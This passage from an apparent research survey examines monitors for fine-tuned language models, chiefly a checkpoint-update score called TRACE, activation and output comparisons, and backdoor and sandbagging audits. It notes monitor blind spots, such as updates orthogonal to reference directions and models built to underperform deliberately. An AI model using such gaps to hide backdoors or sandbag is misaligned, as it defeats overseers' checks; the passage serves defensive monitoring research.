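Unlike a backdoor, a gradual loss of safety has no trigger, and researchers have not found a subspace specific to safety. In *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead compare whole updates with known examples. They fine-tune some copies of a model to comply with harmful requests, some to refuse them, and some on ordinary chat, mathematics and code.

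Let C be the average harmful update, and N the midpoint between the average refusal update and the average ordinary one. Their method, TRACE, finds the non-negative numbers a and b that make

aC + bN

as close as possible to an unknown update. The score is a/(a + b), so it runs from 0 to 1.

Bao and colleagues tested this on 760 fine-tunes of four models with 7 to 8 billion weights. As the harmful share of the training data rose from 0% to 100%, the score rose too, with rank correlations of at least 0.986. Models fine-tuned on the same harmful requests, but with refusals as the answers, scored much lower, so TRACE responds to what a model learns to do with such requests and not just to the topic.

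They also compared TRACE with other measures, including *CANARY* (2026), which compares activations on a set of test prompts. The table shows the chance that a randomly chosen harmful fine-tune scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Measure | Same data as the references | Harmful answers against refusals | Different harmful data set | Entirely new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
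| Length of the update | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Strongest singular directions | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| CANARY | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| TRACE | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The second row adapts Zhong and Raghunathan's method to attention matrices that it does not normally use, because the LoRA fine-tunes changed only those matrices, so it is not a fair test of their monitor. The low scores for length are more informative, because they show that the distance a model has moved does not indicate whether the movement was harmful.

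TRACE's results give some support to reading (d). Harmful fine-tunes of the same model on different data evidently share a component that harmless ones mostly lack, even if most of each update points in other directions. The best score came from averaging many known examples and comparing them with both refusals and ordinary training, rather than from using the strongest direction of a single update.

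But the score ignores any part of the update that C and N don't explain. An update equal to 0.03C + 0.01N plus a huge change at right angles to both would score 0.75, the same as 3C + N alone. A developer should also check how much of the update the two averages explain. Bulut notes that TRACE needed backdoored examples among its references to detect backdoors, and even then reached only 0.72 on the scale used in the table.

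### Changes in capability

A loss of capability is harder to tie to a direction, because damage in many directions can cause it. Altaf's random updates ruined a model's mathematical ability, but they would have been almost perpendicular to any axis chosen in advance, so a monitor on one axis would probably have detected almost nothing.

Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, would also have been a misleading sign of damage if used alone. On Wikipedia articles, it rose from 18.1 to 33.1 after the random updates that ruined the model, but to 50.1 after the real update that made the model a working assistant.

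The amount of movement is no more reliable, because the same movement can evidently be too large for one ability and not for another. Altaf took the update that had produced the assistant and shrank it by about a quarter, scaling each matrix's update by a single factor so that its direction stayed the same. Accuracy on the mathematics problems rose from 62.3% to 65.8%. Shrinking the update further lowered accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 25.9% to 22.9%, although that change was within the margin of error.

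Cai and colleagues use directions to forecast gains in reasoning capability, but their method needs earlier copies of the model from the same training run and the accuracy of each. Someone who has those can keep measuring accuracy instead.

### Running the model instead

An ordinary test is usually a better monitor of capability than chosen directions are. A hundred mathematics problems would have revealed the damage to Altaf's models, because chance typically moves a score near 60% by only about 5 percentage points on a test that long. The main weakness of a test is that it covers only the abilities someone thought to include.

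The monitor can also fail if a model underperforms on purpose. Kocher and colleagues describe an exercise in which auditors examined five models, two of which had been set up to do badly on certain tasks. The auditors classified only one of the five correctly.

Safety tests have a similar gap, since a backdoor stays hidden unless a prompt contains the trigger. Comparing output probabilities can reveal some of these backdoors. Bulut ran the original and fine-tuned models on the six example tasks, without the trigger, and listed the tokens that fine-tuning had made at least twice as likely. With this list, GPT-6 Astra flagged 46 of the 47 fully fine-tuned backdoors, compared with 40 from the weights, and 41 of the 48 LoRA backdoors, compared with none from the weights. It also flagged one of 160 separately trained clean models. The comparison took only twelve passes through the models. It worked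 because the hidden word had become more likely even without the trigger.

Output comparisons can still miss a small amount of harmful training data. *CANARY* describes a test that exaggerates the difference between two models' outputs and checks 30 answers for harm. It gave no signal until harmful medical advice made up 7.5% of the training data, and even then only 4 of the 30 answers were harmful. The same test detected no harm after fine-tuning on a harmless legal persona or on random tokens. A monitor of safety drift needs controls like these two fine-tunes, and CANARY's activation measure did not separate them from clean models either.

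An automated investigator can combine several sources of evidence. Bulut cites a 2025 study of one that could read the fine-tuning data and question both the original and fine-tuned models. It flagged the model in 56.2% of its audits of eight adversarial fine-tunes, at a threshold that gave false alarms in 1% of its audits of five benign ones. If those rates held for 10 harmful models among 1,000, about 36% of the flags would be correct, more than in any of the single-monitor examples above. But five benign fine-tunes are far too few to establish a 1% false-alarm rate for the many kinds of fine-tune that developers release.
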